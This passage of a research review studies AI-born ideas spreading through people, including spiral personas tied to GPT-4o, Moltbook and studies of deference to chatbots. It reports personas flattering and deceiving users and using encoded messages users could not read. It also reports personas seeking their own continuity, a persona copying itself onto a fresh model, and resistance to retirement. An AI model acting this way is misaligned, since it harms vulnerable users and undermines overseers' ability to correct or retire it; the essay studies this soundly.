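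Lopez found almost nothing like this before January 2025, a few cases over the next three months, and a sudden rise at the start of April. Nearly all the cases traced back to ChatGPT, and probably to GPT-4o. OpenAI had released that model in May 2024, so a later change to it probably set off the rise. Lopez suspects an update on March 27. Many people blamed the flattering update that OpenAI withdrew in the spring, but it came out several weeks after the rise began. Users often mention the feature that let ChatGPT remember past conversations, but it arrived on April 10, also slightly too late.

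A typical case went through these stages, though the timing and order varied:

1. Awakening, around April. The user reports that a chatbot has come alive, sometimes after pasting in a text that promises to bring this about.
2. Partnership, around May. The user introduces the persona on Reddit, usually with a manifesto that the AI wrote. The two call themselves a "dyad", often describe themselves as lovers or friends, and the user's earlier interests fade from the account.
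3. Projects, around June. The pair write texts to awaken personas in other people's chatbots, save descriptions that could revive the persona on another model, start websites and forums, or campaign for AI rights.
4. The spiral, around July. AI writes nearly everything the account posts, and personas hold long conversations with one another through their users.
5. Recovery, mostly from August. Users go back to their old interests. What most often breaks the spell is a lie from the AI that is too blatant to ignore.

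Many of these pairs promoted Spiralism, a quasi-religion in which "the Spiral" stands for AI unity, self-awareness and endless growth. Lopez couldn't tell whether its followers shared a doctrine or the models just kept returning to the same themes. The stated purpose of many of the manifestos was to get Spiralism into the training data of future models. In one conversation, two personas switched to an encoding their users probably couldn't read. Lopez decoded the messages and found, among other things, a commitment to non-violence.

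In her account, the effects on users ranged from preventing suicide to causing it. She judged most cases harmful, mainly because the persona reinforced false beliefs, and called the harmful ones parasitic.

Her sample has serious limits. She could only see people who posted in public, and nobody knows how many others had a similar conversation, found it odd and stopped. She classified the cases alone and kept users' specific delusions out of the article to protect their privacy, so readers can't check her judgment. She lists heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness and an interest in mysticism among the strongest predictors, but she had no comparison group, and forums about AI consciousness probably attract people interested in mysticism anyway.

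Lopez estimated about 10,000 cases at one point in 2025, according to TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?*, which calls the number uncertain. In her article, she assumes that ChatGPT had 190 million daily users, so this would be roughly one user in 19,000.

### Contagion or a common source

People could have passed spiral ideas to one another, which would show an idea spreading through people. But GPT-4o could instead have given the ideas to thousands of people separately.

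Some evidence suggests that these ideas spread from person to person. In the transcripts Lopez could find, the user had often begun with an awakening text from someone else. She tried a few of these texts on ChatGPT 5, a newer model, and about half produced the right sort of character. The Week's *Spiralism is the new cult AI users are falling into* quotes a Rolling Stone report that many believers were working together to spread their ideas on Reddit and Discord.

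Other evidence suggests that the ideas had a common source. Some users were upset to find that strangers had published what they took to be their own discoveries, which suggests that the same themes had come up in separate conversations. Most of the preaching may also have had little effect. Brinsa (2026), summarizing an investigation by The Verge in *A Religion With No Church*, says many Spiralist accounts drew little or no engagement.

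A commenter on Lopez's article compared the awakening texts to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold. A prion transmits very little information, because the other protein could already take that shape. An awakening text might likewise trigger something the model was already prone to do. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues found support for this in *Mind Viruses* (2026), a study of ideas designed to spread among AI agents. The ideas ranged from whale conservation to the supremacy of one country, but the models kept adding talk of consciousness, resonance and science fiction. These themes were about as common in first drafts as in versions selected for spreading well, so they seem to come largely from the models' own associations.

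A little arithmetic shows what researchers would need to measure. Let S be the number of cases that start spontaneously in conversation with a model, and R, as before, the average number of further cases that each case causes. If R is below 1:

total cases = S / (1 − R)

If R was 0.1, 9,000 of Lopez's 10,000 cases began spontaneously, and if it was 0.5, 5,000 did. Either way, the outbreak dies away once the model stops starting new cases. Nobody has estimated R for Spiralism, but Lopez saw the phenomenon decline noticeably in August 2025, after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which suggests R was below 1.

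### The idea as the parasite

Raymond Douglas, one of Kulveit's coauthors on the gradual disempowerment paper, took the word "parasitic" literally. In *Persona Parasitology*, published in February 2026, he asked what the study of parasites would predict about spiral personas.

Douglas thinks the parasite being copied is the underlying idea, a pattern of information that can exist in both people and models, and that the persona is more like a symptom. A kind and sincere persona can therefore still be part of a harmful pattern. For instance, a persona that expresses deep distress about being shut down may get users to post on its behalf, whether or not it feels anything. Douglas concludes that a persona's good intentions don't guarantee safety, but he doesn't conclude that people should ignore such pleas.

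He then applied the trade-off between harm and spread to each way the idea could travel:

| Route | What the idea needs from the user | Harm Douglas expects |
|---|---|---|
| A long private relationship | To stay well enough to keep coming back | Low, perhaps even a benefit |
| Preaching online | To stay well enough to post | Higher, and a dramatic breakdown might attract attention |
| Training data for later models | To upload the text once | Potentially very high |
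| Messages between AI systems | Nothing | No selection against harming people |

Douglas calls it "pretty unclear" whether ideas that travel by the last route would become harmful to people.

He made four predictions:

1. Within about a year, distinct variants will appear, each suited to a particular route or audience. If the phenomenon still looks uniform in late 2026, that is evidence against strong selection.
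2. Features that help the idea spread will persist, such as the wish for continuity, campaigning for AI rights and partnerships with users. Decorations such as spirals and alchemical symbols will drift or disappear.
3. If AI companies suppress these personas, subtler ones will appear within months.
4. Cases will divide into many that do little harm and some that do a great deal, with fewer in between. Douglas was especially unsure of this one.

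### How the predictions have fared

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have repeated Lopez's survey, so none of the four has been properly tested. The available evidence is mostly against them.

There are a few signs of new variants. A little over a year after the first reports, Pollak joked in *Spiralware* that people who want to become one with the divine intelligence can now get an app for it. The app could be a variant adapted to a new route, or the same ideas in a new form. However, a commenter on Douglas's post said that new cases had stopped forming at scale once GPT-4o was gone. Douglas had acknowledged that a small outbreak might produce too few generations for variants to diverge, in which case parasitology would be a poor guide to what happens next.

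The second prediction may be half right. Personas express a wish for continuity in both the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues and Lopez's cases. But the mystical language may help ideas spread. When the researchers removed it, ideas generally spread somewhat less well, especially harmful ones. Douglas had mentioned this possibility. If models produce such imagery unprompted, it may not drift until the models change.

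OpenAI's response to awakened personas was the best test of the third prediction. According to *persona self replication experiment*, a post connected with Douglas's research, the company first trained its models not to support these personas, then moved suspicious conversations to a different model, and finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The awakening texts are still online and some users badly want their companions back, but moving a persona to another model generally doesn't work well. One commenter on Lopez's article reported reviving the same character on Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi, though models that reason before answering tended to drop it. No wave of subtler personas seems to have followed, so the prediction looks like it failed, although well-camouflaged personas would be hard to notice.

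Evasion was also difficult in the laboratory. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a short warning made AI agents almost completely immune, and they tried but failed to develop ideas that could get past it.

The fourth prediction is the hardest to check, because users in quiet, harmless relationships with a persona have little reason to tell anyone. The laboratory results complicate the last row of Douglas's table, because harmful ideas spread less well among AI agents than benign ones, and some models rejected them entirely. Safety training may therefore replace some of the selection against harm that existed when ideas needed living people to spread. The effect was uneven, since other models adopted an ideology of AI supremacy and passed it on.

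OpenAI's success might be hard to repeat. The company controlled the model and the computers it ran on, it was willing to train against the personas, and no other developer offered a model on which they could continue. Douglas thinks it was fortunate that GPT-4o was a closed model that OpenAI could switch off, and that few of the users involved had the skills to retrain an open one.

More capable AI could supply those skills. In the self-replication experiment, a GPT-4o persona with technical help from Claude got a fresh copy of GPT-4o to take on its character. When researchers showed the persona pairs of answers, one its own and one the copy's, it picked out its own only 58% of the time, not clearly better than guessing. This is limited evidence that the retraining worked, because the persona did even worse when the other answer came from an ordinary GPT-4o given the same instructions. The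 retrained copy also favored the character without instructions, which is better evidence. The effect on Llama, another company's model, was much smaller.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI first replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT on August 7, 2025. Some users mourned it as they would a friend or a lover. Others protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company brought the model back for paying customers. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) dates OpenAI's next retirement notice to January 29, 2026. Protests failed this time, and OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February.

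For a few months, public pressure kept a model running after its owner had decided to retire it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites one researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional closeness can lead its users to oppose its retirement. If so, models that inspire attachment would have an advantage over those that don't, even if no model ever asked for help. Lopez worries that future models will learn from the episode that this tactic works.

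Most campaigners gave more ordinary reasons, though. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyzed 1,482 posts and found that 402 (27%) expressed attachment to the model as a companion. Many others complained that the change had disrupted their work or that OpenAI had taken away their choice. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) found that reactions in Japanese and English differed greatly. Some groups of users were quick to grieve, while others responded with protest, irony or jokes. The retirement was the same everywhere, so the difference must have come from the users and their cultures.

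Customers have also campaigned successfully for products that can't talk, as when Coca-Cola brought back its original recipe in 1985 after a similar revolt. To show that the idea for #keep4o began with AI, researchers would need conversations in which GPT-4o suggested the campaign before users did. Some spiral personas campaigned for their own continuity, but nobody has shown that they started #keep4o or accounted for much of it.

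### Moltbook and its mock religion

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, seemed to offer a clearer case. AI agents are programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks. People could watch but weren't supposed to post. Hyde (2026) reports in *Prophet bots* that the site had 1.5 million registered accounts within four days. The agents discussed their own consciousness, published manifestos against humanity and founded Crustafarianism, a religion based on crustaceans and the shedding of shells. Screenshots soon made news around the world.

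People had far more to do with this than the screenshots suggested. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, notes that roughly 17,000 human accounts operated the 1.5 million agents, and that a security hole let anyone post as any agent. Li also tried to work out which agents were acting on their own. An agent left alone wakes on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, whereas a person can tell it to post at any time. Li therefore measured how irregular each agent's posting was:

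irregularity = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

Gaps between posts of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours have a coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) of 0.18, which looks like a timer. Gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but a coefficient of 1.3, which looks more like a person stepping in. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classed 15.3% as autonomous (below 0.5), 54.8% as under human influence (above 1) and the rest as ambiguous.

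The founding post of Crustafarianism came from an agent that posted at irregular intervals. Li traced six topics that had attracted attention, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent. After a security breach took the site offline for 44 hours and its agents had to log in again, the share of posts about Crustafarianism fell from 0.51% to 0.18%.

The timing method is rough, because a technical fault can also make an agent's timing irregular. Li's other signs of human involvement, such as promotional language, showed no connection with timing. Li also explains the restart in two conflicting ways, writing in one place that agents under human control returned first because somebody had to log them in, and in another that autonomous agents returned first because nobody had to. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the finding that people could and did post through the agents.

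*When Agents Talk* (2026) says that Moltbook's agents weren't fully autonomous, but that their behavior can't be reduced to human activity either. Its main concern is a few people influencing large numbers of agents at once without their owners' knowledge.

The agents did little to spread one another's ideas. On average, 91% of the material on Li's six topics was in new posts rather than replies. When one agent commented on another's post, the other commented in return about 1% of the time, compared with 20% to 30% in human networks. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched Moltbook for self-replicating ideas that spread from agent to agent. They found several attempts but no evidence that any was very successful.

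Crustafarianism is therefore weak evidence about ideas that begin with AI. A person probably started it or helped start it, agents added to it, and people shared screenshots of it because they found them funny or alarming.

### Why people passed the ideas on

Spiralism is a better case, but users may have had ordinary reasons for taking part.

Many of the cases began with flattery. A user makes a grand remark, the model agrees and makes a grander one, and the user goes further. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found this pattern in the conversations of people who had developed delusions. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express it too in its next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Notes from the audit in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describe GPT-4o claiming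 consciousness and GPT-5 calming the user down, which fits the link between spiral personas and GPT-4o.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) argues that a chatbot's flattery could mislead even a perfectly logical reasoner. For example, a man might give his new theory of physics a 1% chance of being right and assume that a chatbot is twice as likely to agree with a true theory as with a false one. After ten separate endorsements, he should logically be about 91% confident. But if the chatbot would have agreed with any theory, its endorsements are not evidence, and his confidence should have stayed at 1%.

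A commenter on Lopez's article suggested that some users recruited others out of misguided altruism, which flattery doesn't explain. These users believed that a new kind of mind was suffering and needed their help, and anyone who believed that might post strange texts on Reddit too. The commenter compared Lopez's approach to an account of Christianity that describes how the Bible "infects" its readers without mentioning what Christians believe.

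Lopez replied that a user's good motives don't make a persona harmless. She also thought many users acted out of an inflated sense of their own importance, which the AI had encouraged. Others in the discussion suspected that the users had already felt this way and the AI had only reinforced it.

Another reader defended Lopez's approach, arguing that personas that claim to be sentient will spread better whether or not they are, so it's possible to study the spread without settling the claim. The reader is right, but concedes the first commenter's main point, because such claims spread only if people believe them and care. Altruism is therefore compatible with the argument about selection, since it is the reason selection would favor personas that plead for help.

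Some of the activity was probably role-play. Commenters noticed stock phrases from science fiction and internet horror, and Lopez found the personas' plans for a successor civilization very silly. But people who are only playing a game can usually stop, whereas one commenter described a trancelike state from April to late June, with little food or sleep. Some users also grieved in August. Posts alone can't show how many others were playing along.

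The remaining explanation is that Spiralism was a cult like any other. In *Why AI resembles a charismatic religious leader*, the religion scholar Morgan Shipley compares chatbots with gurus and argues that AI can act as a charismatic figure without a stage, a church or disciples. A commenter on Douglas's post also compared GPT-4o to a guru who discovers that vague spiritual talk wins admirers. But cults normally depend on members who watch and encourage one another. Some Spiralists had such a group on Discord, while many others posted to almost nobody. For them, the chatbot seems to have taken the place of other members, which no earlier religious text could do.

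Flattery and the models' stock themes probably started most cases, and altruism and self-importance led some users to pass the ideas on. This is consistent with Kulveit and colleagues' argument, which requires only that some ideas spread better than others. But it also suggests an easy remedy, since a company can train a model to flatter less.

### What scale would count as evidence

Many people could pick up ideas from a chatbot. *The Guru in Your Pocket* (Shipley, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which about one in ten American adults, and one in five of those under 30, said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice. One in ten American adults is more than 25 million people. Even if all of Lopez's 10,000 cases were American, they would be less than one in 2,500 of those users. This is about what one would expect if chatbots occasionally reached people already inclined toward mysticism,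 and it is far too small to shift the values of a whole society.

The rate of spread would be more informative than the total number of believers. If each believer recruited an average of 1.2 others before losing interest, 10,000 believers would become 10 million in 38 generations, or a little over three years if a generation took a month. At an average of 0.8, fewer than 1,000 would be left after 11 months. A movement of a few thousand people that kept growing after the model that started it was gone would be stronger evidence of spread through people than a million believers who had all talked to the same chatbot.

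If the ideas reached people who rarely use chatbots, that would also suggest they spread through people, because these believers would have to learn them from friends, books or sermons, as people learn most religions. Researchers could check by asking a random sample of believers where they first came across the ideas, which Lopez couldn't do by reading posts.

The growth of an AI-made religion would not by itself show culture turning against people, because the religion could be harmless. Kulveit and colleagues also predict that the ideas that spread will increasingly cause their followers to lose money, health or control over their lives, and that AI will help those ideas persist despite the harm. Spiralism badly harmed some of its followers, but many of them left within months.

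Counting the people affected could still miss the most serious cases. Douglas finds it plausible that the worst outcomes will look more like an AI system winning over a few influential people than like an epidemic. One head of government influenced by a persona could matter more than 10,000 Reddit users, and a survey of Reddit would not find that person.

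## Are people coming to treat AI judgment as the final word?

Hundreds of millions of people already ask chatbots for help and advice, while few will ever join a movement that began with a chatbot. If the people asking came to treat the answers as final, AI could shape a culture even if no one joined such a movement.

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to move her mother, who has dementia, into a care home. AI could enter into the decision in several ways:

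- She asks what local homes cost and how people with dementia usually settle in, then makes up her own mind. She is using AI for information.
- She asks what she should do, and does it without checking the reasoning. She is deferring to AI in a particular case.
- Her brother, her cousins and the social worker think it would be irresponsible of her to go against the AI's advice, whatever she makes of it herself. They share a norm that people ought to defer.

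Deference to AI is a cultural change only when it is a norm, because people learn norms from one another and a norm affects even those who have never been impressed by a chatbot. A million people could defer to AI in private without any of them thinking that others should, and most of the evidence is about this private deference.

### Deference in real conversations

The largest study is *Who's in Charge*, which covers 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and the other two were Kulveit's coauthors Douglas and Duvenaud.

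They call a conversation disempowering if it makes someone's beliefs less accurate, or leads them to value judgments that aren't really their own or to actions that don't fit their values. For example, someone might be deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI system could convince them that the forest is only scrubland, which distorts their beliefs. It could pressure them into putting economic needs first, which distorts their values. Or it could draft a public comment that misstates their position, and they might send it anyway because they are short of time.

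The researchers couldn't observe people's real values, so they mostly measured whether a conversation had the potential to do any of this. Claude Opus 4.5 graded each conversation, after a smaller model had filtered out irrelevant ones. On values, a user who occasionally asks for Claude's opinion counts as mild, and one who regularly asks it to judge right and wrong counts as moderate. Severe cases involve statements like "I only trust your ethical guidance". Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its own summary:

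| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Values | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The rates depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with under 1% of those about software. Users usually asked for the AI's judgment, with questions like "am I wrong?" and "what should I do?", and seldom pushed back on the answer.

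Signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018% they seemed to have acted against their own values. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude wrote, then came back to say "it wasn't me". The researchers found no confirmed cases of distorted values, but they could have confirmed one only if the user had recognized it and said so in the same conversation.

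Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than to others. Approval fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or made a judgment that wasn't their own. It stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. People can learn from bad advice only if they discover that it was bad.

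The researchers also looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift toward those subjects can't fully explain the increase. But the people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss their problems. Signs of actual harm rose in the summer and then fell again. Together, these findings are weak evidence that people are deferring more to AI.

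The data come from one company's users, and that company's own model did the grading. More than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's, but this is a weak test of accuracy because, on a four-level scale, a grader that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every grade except "severe". Anthropic acknowledges that AI companies' published analyses often answer the companies' own questions, and has let three outside institutions run their own studies on Claude data.

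The study also looked at individual conversations and didn't follow users over time. If users each had three conversations a day and severe conversations were spread evenly among them, a rate of 1 in 2,100 would mean that each user had a severe conversation about values roughly every two years, which would be closer to a general habit. The rate would be the same if one user in 2,100 had only severe conversations and everyone else had none, which would be a serious problem for a small group.

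The researchers deliberately separate disempowerment from deference, so low rates of severe disempowerment don't mean that deference is rare. Someone who follows Claude's accurate instructions for a tax return without checking any of them has deferred completely, but would probably be graded "none" for disempowerment.

### Following advice that is wrong

Experiments can test deference more directly, because researchers can make the AI give wrong answers. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, did this in three experiments with 1,372 people, using puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In a famous example of such a puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

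In the first experiment, some of the 359 participants worked alone and the rest could consult GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. People working alone got 45.8% right. Those with access to AI got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. They also rated their confidence higher, at 77% on average, compared with 65% for people working alone.

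Participants consulted the AI on about half the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed its answer 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", or adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They distinguish it from offloading, in which people hand over a task but keep thinking, as they might with a calculator.

The 79.8% figure overstates how much the AI changed people's minds. Many people would have given those wrong answers anyway, since people working alone got more than half the puzzles wrong. When the AI was wrong, having access to it lowered the average score by 14.3 points, from 45.8% to 31.5%. People consulted it on only about 53% of those puzzles, and it presumably made no difference to the rest. So when people consulted the AI and it was wrong, it turned a right answer into a wrong one roughly 27% of the time, on balance.

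Following the AI wasn't foolish either, at least at first, because nobody had told participants that it would be wrong about half the time, and ordinary chatbots usually do better. In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some people 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them immediately whether they were right. This group rejected 42.3% of the wrong AI answers they saw, compared with 20.0% in a control group, but still followed more than half. They did about as well with the AI available (63.3% correct) as on a puzzle they had to solve without it (64.2%).

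People also follow AI advice outside the laboratory. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Most of them spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of this group reported following its advice. The figure was 62% among people with very severe problems and above 60% for high-stakes advice.

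In a control group that talked to the chatbot about hobbies, 59.5% also reported following its advice, so people were probably often just trying easy suggestions. The study couldn't show whether participants had thought the advice over before following it. If they had, they weren't fully deferring to the chatbot. The advice was mostly safe, but after a few weeks those who received it were no better off than those who had talked about hobbies.

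### Advice about right and wrong

Unlike solving a puzzle with a correct answer, choosing a care home requires the woman to weigh her mother's wishes against her own life. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes "The Ethicist" column in *The New York Times*. As The Decoder reports, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They judged GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and found no significant difference in nuance.

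The study measured how good the advice seemed, and fluent writing can make advice seem better than it is. In Scientific American, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus urged readers to treat such findings with skepticism. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to an earlier study that compared ChatGPT with undergraduates, attributes ChatGPT's advantage to style. Readers can also admire a column without following its advice.

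People seem to want reasons before they change their moral judgments. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), participants who saw only an AI's verdict on a moral question mostly kept their own view. When they also saw its reasoning, they conformed about as often as people under social pressure from other humans. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a separate experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with bad justifications. Both results are evidence against blind deference to AI. But a model can produce a plausible argument for almost any verdict, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion.

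Chatbots tend to take the user's side. Stanford (2026) describes a study in *Science* in which models often endorsed what users had done in disputes with other people, even when it was harmful or illegal. Afterward, users were less empathetic and more convinced that they were right, and they preferred the agreeable models.

Much of what looks like deference may therefore be people finding support for what they already think. A man who asks an AI whether he was right to shout at his sister, and hears that he was, hasn't given up his own judgment, and he might have closed the chat if the AI had told him to apologize. To find out whether people treat AI as the final word, researchers need cases where someone has already formed a firm view and the AI disagrees.

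### Trust in chatbots and distrust of AI

The most relevant surveys are the Global Dialogues, in which the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, surveys about 1,000 people from around 70 countries every two months. In one round, 58% of participants trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, while 28% trusted elected officials to do so, according to Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*.

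The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* restates this as 58% of people trusting chatbots more than their representatives. The two claims differ, because someone who trusts chatbots and representatives equally counts toward the first 58% but not the second. The trust figure also varies. Agnew, the project's research director, gives 56.6%, and the project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* gives 50%.

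On a question closer to deference, about 38% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that agreement rose slightly with each round between March and August 2025. With samples of about 1,000, each figure has a margin of error of roughly three percentage points, so the rise could be due to chance. The comparison is also a weak test of deference to AI, because many people distrust their politicians. Participants still trusted family doctors and public research institutions more than chatbots.

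Polls about AI in general show much more wariness. *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026) ranks AI as the tenth most distrusted of 198 industries and other categories that the polling company Morning Consult tracks, and reports that trust is falling while use rises. The OECD (2026), an organization of mostly rich countries, found that more than four in ten people thought AI could help governments improve services or cut costs, but fewer expected governments to put proper safeguards in place. In a survey by the consultancy BCG (2026), nearly two-thirds of people wanted human oversight built into digital public services.

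These results are compatible, because people can distrust an industry and still like the product they use every day. In the Global Dialogues, 55% of respondents trusted chatbots, but only about 34% trusted the companies that make them. Many patients similarly trust their own doctor but distrust the drug industry.

But trusting AI is different from having a norm of deferring to it. A person can trust her chatbot and still think others should be free to decide whether to use one. She can also distrust AI but follow it at work because her manager would ask why she hadn't. Researchers could measure this norm better by asking what people expect of one another. Would they think less of a doctor who decided against an AI's diagnosis? Should a judge have to explain departing from an AI's recommendation, and should a judge have to explain accepting one? If most people thought only the departure needed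 explaining, AI would have become the default authority.

### How deferring could become an obligation

Such a norm could develop for sensible reasons, because AI advice is often right, or at least better than the alternatives people have. Research described in MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* found that following AI advice would bring people's saving and spending closer to what standard economic models recommend, though the advice handled changes in income poorly. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts compared AI advice on well-being with the top-voted answers on Reddit and preferred the AI's.

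As AI gets more accurate, checking it becomes harder to justify. Suppose an accountant needs 10 minutes to check an AI's answer and catches half of its mistakes, and each mistake she misses takes five hours to put right. Checking saves time only if:

chance of a mistake × 0.5 × 300 minutes > 10 minutes

Checking therefore saves time overall only if the AI is wrong more than about once in 15 answers. If it is wrong once in 50, each check takes 10 minutes and saves an average of 3, so the accountant and her colleagues have a good reason to stop checking.

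Deferring to AI becomes a norm when people start to blame those who don't. Courts often judge a doctor's care partly by what competent colleagues would have done. If most colleagues consult AI, a doctor who doesn't may look negligent when something goes wrong. A manager who ignores a hiring system's ranking or a lawyer who skips AI review of a contract could face the same suspicion.

Blame could make people defer to AI even when their own judgment is better. Suppose a doctor and an AI system disagree about 100 patients, and the doctor is right about 60 of them. She would make 60 mistakes by always following the AI and 40 by always overruling it. But her hospital may be more forgiving of mistakes that the AI also made. If it blames her for a tenth of those, and for half of the mistakes she makes by overruling the AI, she is blamed 6 times for always following the AI and 20 times for always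 overruling it. Deferring therefore protects her from blame, even though it is worse for her patients. Foot-binding persisted in a similar way, because each family acted sensibly given how other families would judge it.

So far this is an argument about incentives, and there is better evidence that people have to use AI than that they have to obey it. In the Global Dialogues, 75% of employees said their employer expected them to use AI at least weekly, and 44% said daily. An employer can require people to consult AI and still hold them responsible for checking it. Judges have so far punished people for trusting AI too much. In 2023, for example, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm over a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented.

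The duty to check AI judgments could weaken as mistakes become rarer. It would weaken sooner, and be harder to restore, if professionals lost the skills they needed to check. But a profession could also require its members to reach their own decision first. A hospital might have doctors write down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The hospital could then compare how often each was right, and doctors would find it easier to defend an independent judgment.

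### When deferring is reasonable

Most people already defer to others on most subjects. Few passengers check a pilot's calculations, and patients take pills whose chemistry they couldn't explain. Shaw and Nave themselves write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", since it may be reasonable to let a statistically better system make the final decision. Davidson thinks handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good.

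Deference is reasonable, though, only if the adviser is more reliable than the person on the question at hand and the person has some evidence of this. A weather forecast easily meets both conditions, because anyone can check it the next day. Advice on whether to leave a husband meets them much less well, because the AI has heard only one side of the story, the user knows things about the marriage that she hasn't typed, and nobody will ever find out how the other choice would have gone.

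The adviser must also work in the person's interest. *Who's in Charge* makes this point about doctors, who control both a patient's treatment and much of what the patient understands about it. Doctors are therefore trained in ethics and bound by rules about consent. Chatbot developers have incentives to keep users happy, and the research on flattery suggests that this already affects the advice chatbots give. A model could have more knowledge than a user's friends and still give her worse advice about her quarrels with them.

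It's hard even to say what reliability would mean on moral questions. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned to give doctors ethical advice from the judgments of a medical ethicist. It couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, and medical ethicists disagree about cases, principles and whole theories. *Limitations of Computational Morality* points out that proposals for artificial moral experts assume that moral expertise exists and that machines can have it. A person can still learn from an AI's moral arguments, or use the AI to spot contradictions in her own views. But she can't check its record on care homes the way she could check the record of a weather forecast.

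Even when deferring is right for each person, it can be worse for everyone together. Suppose doctors misread 10% of scans and an AI system misreads 5%. A patient whose only doctor defers to the AI is better off. But if doctors make their mistakes independently, two of them will both misread the same scan only 1% of the time, so a second opinion will raise the alarm about most errors. If both defer to the same AI, the second opinion adds nothing and 5% of patients get a wrong reading that nobody questions. (The real gap would be smaller, because some scans are hard for everyone.)

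People get second opinions about how to live from relatives, friends and neighbors. Some of these opinions are wrong, but in different ways, and foot-binding ended partly because people who had grown up with it were willing to disagree with their neighbors. A norm of deferring to AI would do the most damage if it made such disagreement look irresponsible.

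## Can a change in a population's values be traced to AI?

Suppose that surveys in 2035 find people less willing to disagree with their doctors and relatives than they were in 2020. A habit of deferring to AI could be the cause, but so could an aging population or a long recession. Researchers would find it hard to tell, for several reasons:

- Almost everyone is exposed to AI. A man who has never opened a chatbot still reads emails and articles that AI helped to write, so he makes a poor comparison with people who use one daily.
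- People choose whether to use AI. Heavy users probably differ from others in age, education and occupation, any of which could explain why their values differ.
- Other causes act at the same time. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, when many countries were recovering from a pandemic and prices were rising fast.
- Researchers rarely measure values. The World Values Survey, which covers dozens of countries, runs in waves about five years apart, and chatbots change a great deal in that time.

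Language is easier to study than values because people speak all day, recordings go back years, and early versions of ChatGPT overused some odd words that nobody else was promoting.

### Words that spread from ChatGPT into speech

The best evidence that AI has changed how people talk comes from Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*. They had GPT models edit thousands of texts written before ChatGPT, including scientific abstracts, emails and student essays, and noted which words the models tended to add. "Delve", "showcase", "boast" and "meticulous" were near the top of the list.

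An essay containing "delve" doesn't show that the writer has picked up the word, because ChatGPT may have added it. Unscripted speech mostly avoids this problem. The researchers have expanded their study since 2024, and it now covers 824,634 podcast episodes up to April 2026, all of which their software classified as spontaneous conversation.

To estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, they built a synthetic control. This is a weighted blend of words that ChatGPT doesn't favor, whose combined popularity closely followed that of "delve" before November 2022. If the blend implies that 2% of episodes should contain "delve" and 3% do, usage is 50% above the expected level. The actual differences were:

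| Podcast topic | 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release | After a later decline |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample of all topics | +9% | −35% |

The early rises in science and technology and in business were statistically significant, and the rise in education narrowly missed significance. In sports podcasts, "delve" became slightly less common.

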